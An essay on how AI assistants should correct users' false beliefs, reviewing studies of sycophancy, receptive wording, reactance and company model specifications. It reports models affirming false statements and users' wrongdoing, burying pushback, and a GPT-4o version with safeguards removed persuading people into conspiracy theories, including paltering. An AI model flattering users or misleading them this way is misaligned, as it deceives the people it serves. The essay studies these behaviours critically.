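When users asked for search terms or academic papers, only 65.3% of responses pushed back on the false statement, and 29.4% of all responses combined pushback with praise or confirmation. So about 45% of the responses that pushed back also endorsed the statement in some way. Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed the two most often, in 60.1% of its responses. Most models tended to affirm the statement first and then disagree.

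In most settings, more than half of the responses that pushed back contained no explicit refutation. In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most of these responses pushed back only indirectly.

The responses also averaged 46.7 lines, only two or three of which contained any pushback. A student skimming for search terms could easily miss those lines, but a test that only checks whether the model disagreed would count the response as a success.

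The researchers also tried making models begin their answers with "Wait a minute". This often increased pushback and reduced praise and hedging, but it sometimes made models dispute true statements.

### What readers believed afterwards

The researchers then showed some of these responses to 300 paid online crowdworkers, 100 each who spoke English, German and Chinese. To hide the study's purpose, the researchers asked them to imagine being a student and pick the best search terms from each response. Participants rated a statement's accuracy from 1 to 5, read the response, listed three search terms and rated the statement again.

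Each person read five responses of the same kind: explicit refutation, indirect pushback, affirmation followed by indirect pushback, or affirmation alone. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered belief in the false statement. The table shows how often people rated the statement inaccurate in their final ratings.

| Language | After indirect pushback | After explicit refutation |
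|---|---|---|
| English | 28.7% | 46.7% |
| German | 28.6% | 43.8% |

Explicit refutation did better, but even then, more than half of the ratings were neutral or called the false statement accurate.

Among Chinese speakers, by contrast, only responses that affirmed the statement and then pushed back indirectly had a significant effect on beliefs. Chinese speakers may be more used to indirect disagreement, but that wouldn't explain why indirect pushback without affirmation did not. They also read about a different set of statements and had more education on average, which could explain the difference. It could also be chance, since only about 25 people read each kind of response in each language.

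The small groups are also a problem for the English and German results. Finding a significant fall after explicit refutation but not after indirect pushback doesn't by itself show that their effects differ significantly.

The responses also differed in more than directness, because the researchers chose them from what models had written. Explicit responses had to contain several refuting phrases, while indirect ones could have pushback on no more than two lines. Explicit refutation may have worked better partly because it repeated the point.

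It is also unclear how far the results apply to ordinary users. Few people have strong feelings about exam facts, and most assistants can correct a myth in far fewer than 46 lines. Crowdworkers have a financial reason to read carefully, so ordinary users might miss even more. But a student who will sit the exam has more reason to care whether the statement is true.

### Missing a correction and resisting one

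If our user still rates the lightning myth at 80 after a correction, she may have resisted the correction or never noticed it. If she resisted it, she knows that the assistant disagreed with her, and she may be angry, think of counter-arguments or just find the evidence weak. If she never noticed it, she may even think the assistant agreed.

*Pushback in a Haystack* can't distinguish these cases because the researchers didn't ask participants whether they had noticed any disagreement. They also didn't measure whether participants felt angry or felt their freedom was threatened. But reactance is an unlikely explanation for the results in English and German. The participants were only pretending to be the student, so the responses didn't contradict their own claims. If people had mainly been resisting pressure, the blunter responses should also have done worse.

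Some readers may also have noticed the pushback and taken it literally. Readers who are told that a statement is an oversimplification could reasonably rate it "somewhat accurate". Something similar may have happened in DeVerna and colleagues' headline experiment, where unsure answers from ChatGPT made people more likely to believe false headlines.

It matters which of these happened because the remedies can conflict. Softer wording may help with a user who resists, but it makes the correction easier to miss. Some invented numbers show how this could go wrong:

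| Wording | Users who notice | Fall in belief among them | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 90% | 25 points | 22.5 points |
| Gentle | 60% | 30 points | 18 points |

The gentle wording persuades people more when they notice the correction, but it corrects less overall. Users would also report less anger on a questionnaire, partly because 40% of them wouldn't know that the assistant had corrected them. Researchers who measured only reactance would therefore recommend the wrong wording.

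### Courtesy with the same verdict

Conversational receptiveness is wording that shows one understands the other person's view while still disagreeing with it. Isley and colleagues give the example of someone asking for an opinion on a poem they like. A receptive critic might say they can see why the person likes the poem but that it has important flaws. A dismissive critic might say that the poem is bad and the person is wrong to like it.

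The researchers list four habits that make people seem receptive: hedging one's claims, emphasising agreement, acknowledging the other person's perspective and putting things positively. Models with these habits can look sycophantic on some tests. To see how much this matters, Isley and colleagues used posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the top commenter said yes.

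A language model reworded these comments to be more receptive without changing the verdict. According to a second model, the verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases. But the reworded comments scored much higher on four common signs of social sycophancy: validating the user's feelings, giving advice indirectly, accepting the user's framing and being positive. Validation and positivity rose the most.

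The study's design partly produced this result, because the instructions for rewording included some of the features that the tests count. But this overlap supports the researchers' argument. A test that counts every acknowledgement of the user's feelings doesn't show whether the model has also given in to the user.

Isley and colleagues then asked 200 people to compare original replies with more receptive versions. Both versions told the person who wrote the post that they were in the wrong. Positive numbers in the table favour the receptive version.

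| Who wrote the original | Difference in quality (seven-point scale) | Which reply the asker would listen to (−2 to 2) | Whom participants would ask for advice (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| A language model | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The large preference in the first row may be largely due to how rude Reddit comments can be. Even with profanity removed, the human comments were much less receptive than the models' replies. The second row is a better guide to AI assistants, and the benefit there was small, perhaps because models are already courteous enough that more courtesy adds little.

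Participants who thought the poster was in the wrong also preferred the receptive versions overall, which suggests that sympathy for the poster doesn't fully explain the preference for gentler replies. For replies originally written by models, though, these participants' quality ratings didn't differ significantly between the two versions.

The experiment measured what people preferred and whom they expected others to listen to. It didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind, and the people who wrote the posts never saw the replies. The researchers also didn't ask participants what verdict each reply gave, so the experiment can't show whether courtesy made the verdict harder to notice.

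People may like a courteous correction more without being more convinced by it. In the experiment with Dr Jones, adding affirmation to a rebuttal increased support for the reply but made little difference to views on vaccination. This result is equally weak evidence that courtesy does little harm and that it makes a correction work better.

### What counts as social sycophancy?

Three of the four signs that Isley and colleagues used come from *ELEPHANT* (2025), which defines social sycophancy as preserving the user's face, or desired self-image, too much. The worry is reasonable, since models affirmed the poster's behaviour an average of 42% of the time on Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

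Taking the user's side can also do harm. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict. But a gentle correction differs from sycophancy because it still tells the user they did something wrong.

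*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ELEPHANT's scores can detect this difference. For each of 50 prompts, a model wrote two replies with the same warm opening and the same reasoning. One ended with the conclusion the evidence supported, and the other agreed with the user regardless of the evidence. ELEPHANT's validation score flagged all the correct replies and 96% of the flattering ones.

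Its framing score did better on these pairs, flagging 10% of the correct replies and 88% of the flattering ones. But when Pulipaka and colleagues varied the style of the correct replies, the score flagged 70% to 96% of them, depending on the style.

The researchers also instructed a model to avoid sympathy and hedging, give orders and challenge the user's assumptions, so that it would do as well as possible on ELEPHANT. The validation score flagged only 2.5% of the resulting 200 replies, but 56.5% failed a separate test of whether they responded properly to what the user had shared. A company that trained its models to lower their ELEPHANT scores could end up with an assistant much like the bossy chatbot in Cox and colleagues' experiment.

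Experts don't agree on where to draw the line either. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, asked 106 of them to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to 3 (highly sycophantic). About 94% thought sycophancy was a significant problem, but individual experts disagreed a lot about particular behaviours. The averages are still informative:

| What the behaviour concerns | Expressed openly | Expressed subtly |
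|---|---|---|
| The user's opinions and claims | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| The user as a person | 1.15 | 0.14 |

Experts considered subtle behaviours concerning opinions, such as hedging in favour of the user's view, about as sycophantic as open agreement. They were close to neutral about subtle behaviours towards the person, such as a generally positive tone. By this standard, an assistant is sycophantic if it gives an unclear verdict on the lightning myth, but not if it is merely pleasant about it. There is some disagreement behind the average, though, because the nearly neutral group also includes withholding feedback that might hurt the user's feelings.

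Researchers still define sycophancy differently. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) treats validation and indirectness as implicit forms of the same tendency as open flattery, and *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses scores adapted from ELEPHANT. *Pander Score* (2026) measures only whether a model's support for a factual claim follows the user's apparent view. This narrower definition is probably more useful for factual corrections, though it can't show whether readers understand the model's position.

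### Deciding first and rewording afterwards

Asking a model to be courteous might make it more sycophantic, even if courtesy and sycophancy are different. Isley and colleagues tested this by describing the same conflict to a model in two ways. In one version, the user was the person asking for a verdict. The other version described a "Person A", whom the model had no reason to please.

The researchers scored each pair of answers 1 if the model blamed the user less than it blamed Person A, 0 if it blamed the user more, and 0.5 if its verdict was the same for both. An average of 0.5 means the model favoured neither version overall.

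| Model | Ordinary answers | Told to be receptive | Answered first, then reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The differences are larger than they look, because equal verdicts pull the average towards 0.5. The share of cases in which the model was softer on the user, minus the share in which it was harsher, is 2 × (*s* − 0.5), where *s* is the average score. For Claude Sonnet 5, this difference went from −6 percentage points to +12 when the researchers told it to be receptive, even though they also explicitly told it to keep its own conclusion.

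Having the model write its ordinary answer first and then reword it mostly avoided the problem. Both models' answers became much more receptive, and their verdicts hardly changed. This makes sense because a model that tries to be agreeable while judging a claim can let the agreeableness affect its verdict, and writing the verdict first leaves only the wording to change.

But a verdict can become less clear without changing. The language model that compared the answers was instructed to ignore hedging and differences in severity. In one case, it treated an unqualified verdict that the user was in the wrong as equivalent to a finding that Person A acted "slightly wrongly". A rewording could turn "this is false" into "this may be an oversimplification", and the comparison might not detect the change.

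Pulipaka and colleagues offer some further evidence that models can be both firm and warm. They tested models in conversations where a simulated user kept pressing for agreement. With ordinary instructions, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed the sycophancy test in 64.4% of conversations. Telling it to put accuracy first cut this to 7.4%, but failures to acknowledge the user properly rose from 5.5% to 41.8%.

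Instructions that asked for both firmness and warmth reduced sycophancy to 24.9%, with almost no failures of acknowledgement. Some trade-off remained, but it was much smaller. The researchers wrote these instructions to suit their own scoring rules, and a language model did the scoring, so the result doesn't show how real users would respond.

### Can both findings hold?

The two findings are compatible if an assistant is courteous to the user and says plainly that the claim is false. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, affirmation meant praising or confirming the false statement. An assistant that calls the lightning myth "insightful" misleads our user, but it can truthfully tell her that many people believe the myth without weakening the correction.

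The researchers considered testing explicit refutation mixed with affirmation, but models produced it too rarely to supply enough examples. So the experiment that measured belief left out the combination that would have been most useful for comparison with Isley and colleagues.

The findings do conflict on hedging, which counts as indirect pushback in one paper and as a sign of receptiveness in the other. Isley and colleagues' receptiveness score rises by 0.107 for each point of hedging on a scale from 0 to 4, and falls by 0.084 for each point of open disagreement, such as "That's incorrect." A designer who tried to maximise this score would therefore have a reason to stop the assistant from saying plainly that the user is wrong.

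However, the designer wouldn't have to avoid "That's incorrect". One clear instance of a feature gets 2 points, so the phrase would lower the receptiveness score by 2 × 0.084 = 0.168. Clearly acknowledging the user's perspective once would add 2 × 0.130 = 0.26, more than offsetting this. Hostility has by far the largest weight, at −0.351 per point, so avoiding insults matters much more than avoiding the word "incorrect". These weights come from people's ratings of how receptive a text was, not from whether it persuaded them.

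Pulipaka and colleagues' rule for judging sycophancy fits both findings. A reply can be polite and express real uncertainty, as long as the user can find the conclusion. It fails if it opens with approval and buries a serious objection among minor suggestions.

### An experiment on explicit and courteous corrections

The best way to settle the question would be to vary explicitness and receptiveness separately. There is a precedent in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026), whose researchers gave several chatbots the same instructions about tone and varied only how they responded to users' views. For our user, the four replies might begin like this:

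| | Plain | Receptive |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | "That's false." | "I can see why that seems right, since strikes are rare. But it's false." |
| Indirect | "That's a bit of an oversimplification." | "I can see why that seems right, since strikes are rare. It's a bit of an oversimplification, though." |

All four replies would continue with the same facts about tall buildings and should be about equally long. The receptive replies acknowledge the user's view without hedging, because adding hedges would change two things at once. The verdict should appear equally early in each reply, or at least within the first two sentences.

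Participants should believe the myths and see the correction while working on something else, such as the school poster. A fifth group would get help with the poster but no correction. Without this group, the experiment could show that one wording works better than another, but not that any of them backfires.

Researchers would measure belief before and after the reply, along with anger and perceived threat to freedom. They should also ask participants whether the assistant had called the claim true, called it false or given no view. That question should come after the final belief rating, because it could alert people to a correction they had missed. Measuring belief again some weeks later would show whether the effects last.

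Different results would point to different explanations:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Belief stays higher after indirect replies, and many people don't know that the assistant disagreed | They missed the correction |
| Belief stays higher after the plain explicit reply than the receptive one, and people are angrier | Courtesy reduces resistance |
| Belief stays higher after the receptive explicit reply, though people are less angry | Courtesy makes the verdict less clear or less convincing |
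| Belief after any reply is higher than in the group without a correction | That wording backfires |

The groups would need to be much larger than the 25 or so people who read each kind of response in each language in *Pushback in a Haystack*. Suppose that changes in belief have a standard deviation of 25 points and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups. At the usual 5% threshold for significance, each group needs about

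2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (25 ÷ 5)² ≈ 392 people

or nearly 2,000 across the five groups. Testing whether courtesy helps explicit corrections more than indirect ones would take about twice as many people per group, because that comparison combines the random variation of four groups instead of two.

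## How should an assistant word a correction?

An assistant should usually say in its first sentence or two that the claim is false, give its best reason, and then help with whatever the user asked for. It doesn't need to give orders or praise the mistaken idea. No experiment has tested all of this advice together on people who hold a false belief. The advice rests on experiments that each tested part of it, and several of those were about plans or recycling instead of facts.

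| Choice | What reactance theory predicts | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the verdict first | No clear prediction about order | Indirect: the disagreement in *Pushback in a Haystack* was easy to miss in long responses | Can sound abrupt |
| State plainly that the claim is false | Slightly more threat than a hedge | Some: explicit refutation did better than indirect pushback among English and German speakers, but not among Chinese speakers | Does more damage when the assistant is wrong |
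| Give reasons and a source | Less threat, because the user can judge for herself | Strong: in *Just the Facts*, conversations without evidence lowered belief much less | Makes the reply longer, and a bad source misleads |
| Offer an alternative explanation | No clear prediction | Indirect: if the myth and the correction compete in memory, a replacement story should help | Can confuse people if it is complicated |
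| Acknowledge the user's view | Less threat | Weak: affirmation won support for Dr Jones's reply but hardly changed views on vaccines | Blurs the verdict if it turns into praise for the claim |
| Avoid commands | Less threat | Good for plans and health behaviour, but little on factual beliefs | Less urgency in an emergency |
| Remind the user that she can check and decide | Less reactance, mainly after a forceful message | Weak: a reminder helped after a forceful recycling message but not after a mild one | Can make a fact sound like a matter of taste |
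| Don't repeat the correction after an objection | Less threat, because pressure adds up | Weak: a single message had most of a full conversation's effect, but on people who had agreed to the discussion | May leave a misunderstanding in place |

Giving reasons makes the largest measured difference, so an assistant with room for only two short sentences should use them for the verdict and a reason. Acknowledging the user's view and reminding her that she can decide both follow from reactance theory, but there is little evidence that either changes beliefs. A few words of each have almost no downside if they don't delay the verdict.

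Stating a correction flatly seems better than hedging it. The evidence mostly favours a flat statement, although reactance theory favours a hedge. A user who doesn't notice a hedged correction gets nothing from it, whereas even the bossy chatbot in Cox and colleagues' experiment made people only mildly angry on average.

### When to hedge

An assistant should hedge when it is unsure, not to be polite. In its October Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. But the ranking depends on whether the answer is right, and the assistant has to choose its wording before it knows that.

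Some invented numbers show what this means for corrections. Suppose that a plain verdict moves people 20 points towards the assistant's answer and a hedged one moves them 8 points, whether or not the answer is right. Suppose also that moving someone a point away from the truth does nine times as much harm as moving them a point towards it does good. If the assistant is right with probability *p*, the average benefit of a plain verdict is

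20 × (*p* − 9 × (1 − *p*))

and the benefit of a hedged verdict is the same with 8 in place of 20.

| Chance that the assistant is right | Plain verdict | Hedged verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | +10 | +4 | 0 |
| 85% | −10 | −4 | 0 |

A hedged verdict is never the best choice here, because the assistant should give its verdict plainly when it is more than 90% confident and give none when it is less confident than that. A hedge can be more useful if it tells the user what is uncertain and how to find out, as in "I'm not sure this drug is safe with alcohol, but a pharmacist can tell you." Vague softening such as "this may be an oversimplification" gives the user neither a verdict nor a next step.

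### An example about antibiotics

Our user has a cold and is flying on Friday. She asks an assistant to write a short message to her doctor requesting antibiotics, so that she will be well in time. Her request assumes that antibiotics cure colds, which is false. The assistant could reply with a command:

> "You must not take antibiotics for a cold. Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics only work on bacteria. Stop asking your doctor for them and rest instead."

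The reason is correct and easy to understand, so this reply would probably weaken her belief even if it irritated her. But "must not" and "stop asking" are orders about decisions that belong to her and her doctor. She also doesn't get her message, and she may write to the doctor herself.

A hedged reply might go like this:

> "It's good that you're planning ahead! Here's a draft: 'I have a bad cold and I'm flying on Friday. Could you prescribe antibiotics so I recover in time?' The benefit of antibiotics for colds is sometimes seen as fairly limited, so your doctor might suggest other options."

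She would probably like this reply, copy the draft and stop reading. The draft repeats the myth in her own name before the assistant has raised any doubt about it. If she does read on, "fairly limited" suggests that antibiotics help a little, and she could sensibly decide that a little help is worth having before a flight.

The third version states the verdict and leaves the decision to her:

> "Antibiotics won't help with a cold, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics only work on bacteria. They can seem to work because most colds clear up within a week or so anyway. A doctor or pharmacist may be able to suggest something for the symptoms. You could send this message: 'I have a bad cold and I'm flying on Friday. What could I take for the symptoms, and is it all right for me to fly?' The NHS website has a page on antibiotics if you'd like to check this."

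| Part of the reply | Purpose | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "Antibiotics won't help with a cold" | She sees the verdict even if she skips to the draft | Might seem abrupt |
| Viruses and bacteria | Gives her a reason that she can check | Leaves out illnesses that resemble colds |
| "It can look as if they work" | Explains why the myth is convincing without agreeing with it | Irrelevant if she has never tried antibiotics for a cold |
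| The draft message | Helps with her actual problem, the flight | Isn't the message she asked for |
| The NHS page | Offers her a real choice, which is whether to check | Adds little, since nobody has pressured her |

The changed draft is the most debatable part. If she still wants to ask for antibiotics, the assistant should write that message. She has heard the correction, a request to a doctor isn't a false statement, and the doctor will decide what to prescribe. A leaflet telling her neighbours that antibiotics cure colds would be different, because it would spread the myth to people who hadn't seen the correction.

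What the assistant should do next also depends on her objection. "But they worked last time" is a new argument, so the assistant should answer that the cold would probably have gone away anyway. If she only writes "I don't agree", the assistant can stand by its verdict in one sentence and continue with the message.

### Trivial errors, dangerous errors and values

Some errors hardly matter. Suppose a user asks how to sear a steak "to seal in the juices". Searing doesn't seal them in, but it improves the flavour, so the recipe works either way. The assistant could correct this in a few words ("sear it for the flavour, though it won't seal in the juices") or leave it alone. A person who gets three such corrections a day may tire of them and take less notice of one that matters. But the assistant shouldn't repeat the myth in its own instructions, since that would endorse it.

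Whether an error is trivial depends on the task. The lightning myth does little harm in a chat about the weather, but the assistant should correct it on a school poster of five facts, where it is a fifth of the content.

A dangerous error justifies a command. If a father asks how much aspirin to give his eight-year-old, who has flu, the reply should begin with "Don't give him aspirin" and immediately explain that it can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that can be fatal in children. Reactance theory predicts that a command will irritate the father more than a suggestion would, but the child's safety matters more. Adding "but it's up to you" would be a mistake, because the child bears the risk and the phrase makes the danger sound debatable. If the father objects, the assistant should repeat the warning, answer his objection and tell him to ask a pharmacist or doctor before giving the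 child any aspirin.

An assistant can warn a user urgently without expressing moral disapproval. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a user asks whether it is bad to take fentanyl, a powerful opioid, twice a week. In the preferred reply, the assistant explains the risk of overdose and suggests where to get help. In the rejected reply, it also explains the danger, but first says it "cannot in good conscience" endorse the habit.

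When a user's decision depends on her values, there may be nothing to correct. Suppose a doctor tells our user that she has a mild bacterial infection that will probably clear up by itself, and she would rather risk the side effects of antibiotics than be ill for an extra day. The assistant can mention facts she may have missed, such as that unnecessary antibiotics help resistant bacteria to spread, but how much weight to give that is a value judgment. The essay *On OpenAI's Model Spec* recommends separating empirical claims from value judgments and giving advice in the form "if X is what you value then do Y".

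Many messages mix factual claims with political positions. Someone may write that vaccines cause autism and that parents should be free to refuse them. The assistant should say plainly that the first claim is false, but the second is a political position. If the assistant disputes both, the user has some reason to think it is pushing a policy, and may dismiss the medical facts as part of that effort.

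### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI published its current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says the document has been reorganised around five values. Two of them bear directly on corrections. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". Burying a verdict to spare someone's feelings would conflict with both values.

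OpenAI also dropped most of its style rules, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), which presumably leaves the exact wording of a correction more to the model's judgment. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new Model Spec similar to an older version in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

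The October 2025 version is no longer in force, but it gives more detail on how OpenAI has thought about disagreement. It told the assistant to "respectfully disagree" where necessary and not to tell even white lies. The assistant could sympathise with why someone might hold an opinion, but it was not to change the facts in its answer because a user had stated one. It was to assume by default that users want to learn the truth, which could justify "gently correcting factual inaccuracies".

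OpenAI wrote that the assistant's intention in a correction was "never to persuade the user" and that it should never become persistent or argumentative. In its example, a user begins, "So you know how the Earth is flat?" In the preferred reply, the assistant says that some people believe this but scientists agree the Earth is roughly a sphere, then asks, "Why do you ask?" In the rejected reply, it opens with an apology, refuses to "endorse" the claim and calls it a misconception.

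If the user then points out that the horizon looks flat, the assistant explains why the Earth looks flat from the ground and describes how a ship's hull disappears before its masts. But if the user only insists that the Earth is flat, the assistant answers that the scientific consensus is that it isn't, and adds, "But I'm not here to persuade you!"

These examples agree with most of the design table. The assistant gives reasons when the user shows interest in them, and stops when she doesn't. The examples are less convincing on plainness, because the preferred opening reports what scientists think without saying that the claim is false. The meaning is still clear in a two-sentence reply about the shape of the Earth, but in a long answer about an obscure medical claim, "the consensus is otherwise" could sound like one opinion among several.

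Saying "I'm not here to persuade you" may calm someone who feels pressured, but it can also suggest that the assistant doesn't much care whether the claim is true, which would make it a poor response to the father with the aspirin. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* also questions why a model should use words to tell users they can believe what they wish.

OpenAI's 2025 document allows persuasion in some cases. When a user writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind", it tells the assistant to argue the other side and treats a refusal as an error. Users and developers could also explicitly override the defaults against lying and sycophancy. *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives human autonomy and intellectual freedom as reasons for having OpenAI's models follow a chain of command that includes instructions from developers and users. A company that builds an app on the model can therefore influence whether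 and how the model corrects users, sometimes without their knowledge.

OpenAI has kept adjusting its assistants' wording in smaller updates. According to its *Model Release Notes*, a February 2026 change made one model better at putting the most important information first, and a March change reduced needless caveats and "overly declarative phrasing" in its successor. In August 2026 the company clarified how its assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises", which is the problem in the antibiotics request.

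In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says more broadly that it wants its Claude models to be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world", and to avoid deceptive actions. It compares this to a person who has good values and is also extremely good at their job. The comparison suggests a sensible test for a correction, which is whether such a person would word it that way. A good pharmacist would tell a customer that the cold remedy she was buying was useless, but wouldn't lecture her in front of the queue.

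The two companies' models may not behave exactly as described. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 document that its models did not yet fully follow it.

### When the chatbot argues for the conspiracy

Anything that makes a correction easier to accept might also make a falsehood easier to accept. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* tested how well a chatbot can raise or lower belief in conspiracy theories, in three experiments with 2,724 Americans. Each person described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers randomly assigned them to a conversation in which GPT-4o argued either for or against the theory, and measured their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after.

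The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed almost all the safeguards. The second used the standard version. In the third, the researchers instructed the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.7 | −12.1 |
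| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to be truthful | 818 | +4.8 | −11.2 |

In the first two experiments, the model was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them. Neither experiment had a control group that discussed an unrelated subject, so any general drift in belief would make one effect look slightly too large and the other slightly too small. The average effects were similar, but in the first experiment 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 8% when it argued in favour.

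People liked the misleading chatbot, which argued for the conspiracy, better than the other one. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger and more informative and found it less adversarial, though they rated the two chatbots as about equally unbiased. Their trust in AI rose after talking to either chatbot, but it rose more after talking to the misleading one.

One conversation was about chemtrails, the theory that aircraft spray chemicals to control people. The model acknowledged the participant's emotions and expressed the same moral outrage, while citing supposed classified documents and laboratory tests. The participant's belief rose from 49 to 99. Designers might add an acknowledgment of feelings to a correction to lower resistance, but here it accompanied a series of false claims.

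After the conversation, the researchers told these participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI rebutted each false claim. The correction didn't backfire. Belief fell by 17.7 points in the first experiment and 14.6 in the second, ending 5.8 and 3.2 points below where it had started. But the correction came straight after the false arguments, so it doesn't show that a belief someone has held for months would be as easy to reverse. It also combined an admission of deceit with detailed counter-arguments. The experiments can't separate the effects of the two, and people misled by a chatbot in ordinary life may get neither.

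OpenAI's own safeguards made no significant difference, but instructing the model to be truthful made a large one. This was partly because the model failed to argue for the conspiracy theory in about 15% of conversations, and those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. It often failed because it began by supporting the theory, then shifted to opposing it as it brought in accurate facts.

For the overall average to be +4.8, the remaining conversations must have raised belief by about

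(4.8 + 0.15 × 14.4) ÷ 0.85 ≈ 8 points

The paper reports a 67% reduction in these conversations compared with the second experiment. But 8 is about 67% *of* 11.9, so the reduction was probably closer to a third. On these figures, about half of the instruction's benefit came from weaker arguments and half from conversations in which the model failed to make the case.

Debunking was almost as effective when the model was instructed to be truthful. But the model could still mislead people without inventing anything, by stressing suspicious facts and omitting the context, which researchers call paltering. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, a model arguing for a conspiracy still raised belief by an average of 8 to 13 points across the three experiments.

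OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to OpenAI's release notes, and newer models may respond differently to the same instructions. Designers still face the same problem, because a persuasive manner doesn't guarantee accurate content.

### Should an assistant lower people's resistance?

Resistance to pressure protects people from manipulation. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, people who were shown that a campaign had told its chatbot to hide its aim changed their opinions only about half as much. Their wariness was reasonable, and a technique for removing it would have helped the campaign at their expense.

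An assistant also has far more influence than any one person. A relative who is wrong about antibiotics misleads a family, but OpenAI says its systems interact with hundreds of millions of people. If a model gives all of them the same mistaken correction, users' stubbornness may be one of the few things that limits the harm.

Users may also accept corrections too easily. Wardle and colleagues suggest that users who know little about how language models produce claims may defer to the model instead of evaluating its claims. They would then believe a myth less for a bad reason, and might accept the next false claim just as readily.

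These arguments support disclosure and restraint. An assistant should be open about disagreeing, and a company that has told it to promote a position should let users know. Restraint would mean dropping a subject when the user wants to, not flattering her before a correction, and not using the assistant's memories of her to find a weak spot. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's current Spec includes guidance on how memories should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. An assistant that remembers a user is anxious about her health could use that to explain a risk kindly, or to frighten her into agreement.

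The people and websites that spread a myth may repeat it every day, even after someone objects. If only assistants limit how often they repeat themselves, some people will keep beliefs that hurt them or their children. The limit on repeating a correction should therefore be looser for myths about aspirin than for myths about the shape of the Earth.

The main reply to the worry about manipulation is that clear, respectful reasons don't manipulate anyone. When the assistant explains that viruses cause colds, the user can examine the explanation, look it up and reject it. Leaving out "you must" removes pressure she would have needed to defend herself against, without disabling her defences. This reply doesn't cover hidden pressure, such as that from the chatbot with the staged slips in Cox and colleagues' experiment.

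One useful test of a technique is therefore whether it would still work if the user knew about it. Giving evidence seems to pass, since in *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds made little difference. Flattery would probably work less well if the assistant announced it beforehand.

It also matters whether a technique works better for true claims than for false ones. Accurate evidence does to some extent, since the instruction to be truthful weakened the case for conspiracies much more than the case against them. Warmth can be added to a false claim as easily as to a true one. So a designer who wants people to accept corrections for good reasons should put most of the effort into the evidence and use courtesy mainly to avoid giving offence.

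Reactance is an unreliable defence against falsehood because it responds to pressure, and false claims can be made gently. Participants found the chatbot that misled them less adversarial than the one that challenged their theory, so anyone who treated irritation as a warning sign would have distrusted the wrong chatbot. An assistant that deliberately irritated users to keep them alert would make its true corrections less effective without protecting users from other sources that mislead them pleasantly.

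But a correction that gives its reasons respectfully can still mislead by leaving something out. Every sentence in the reply about antibiotics is true of colds, but some bacterial infections that need antibiotics begin like a cold. A user with pneumonia could read the reply and decide not to see a doctor. It should add that she needs medical advice if she is short of breath, has chest pain or keeps getting worse, even though this makes the reply longer and its verdict slightly less clear-cut.
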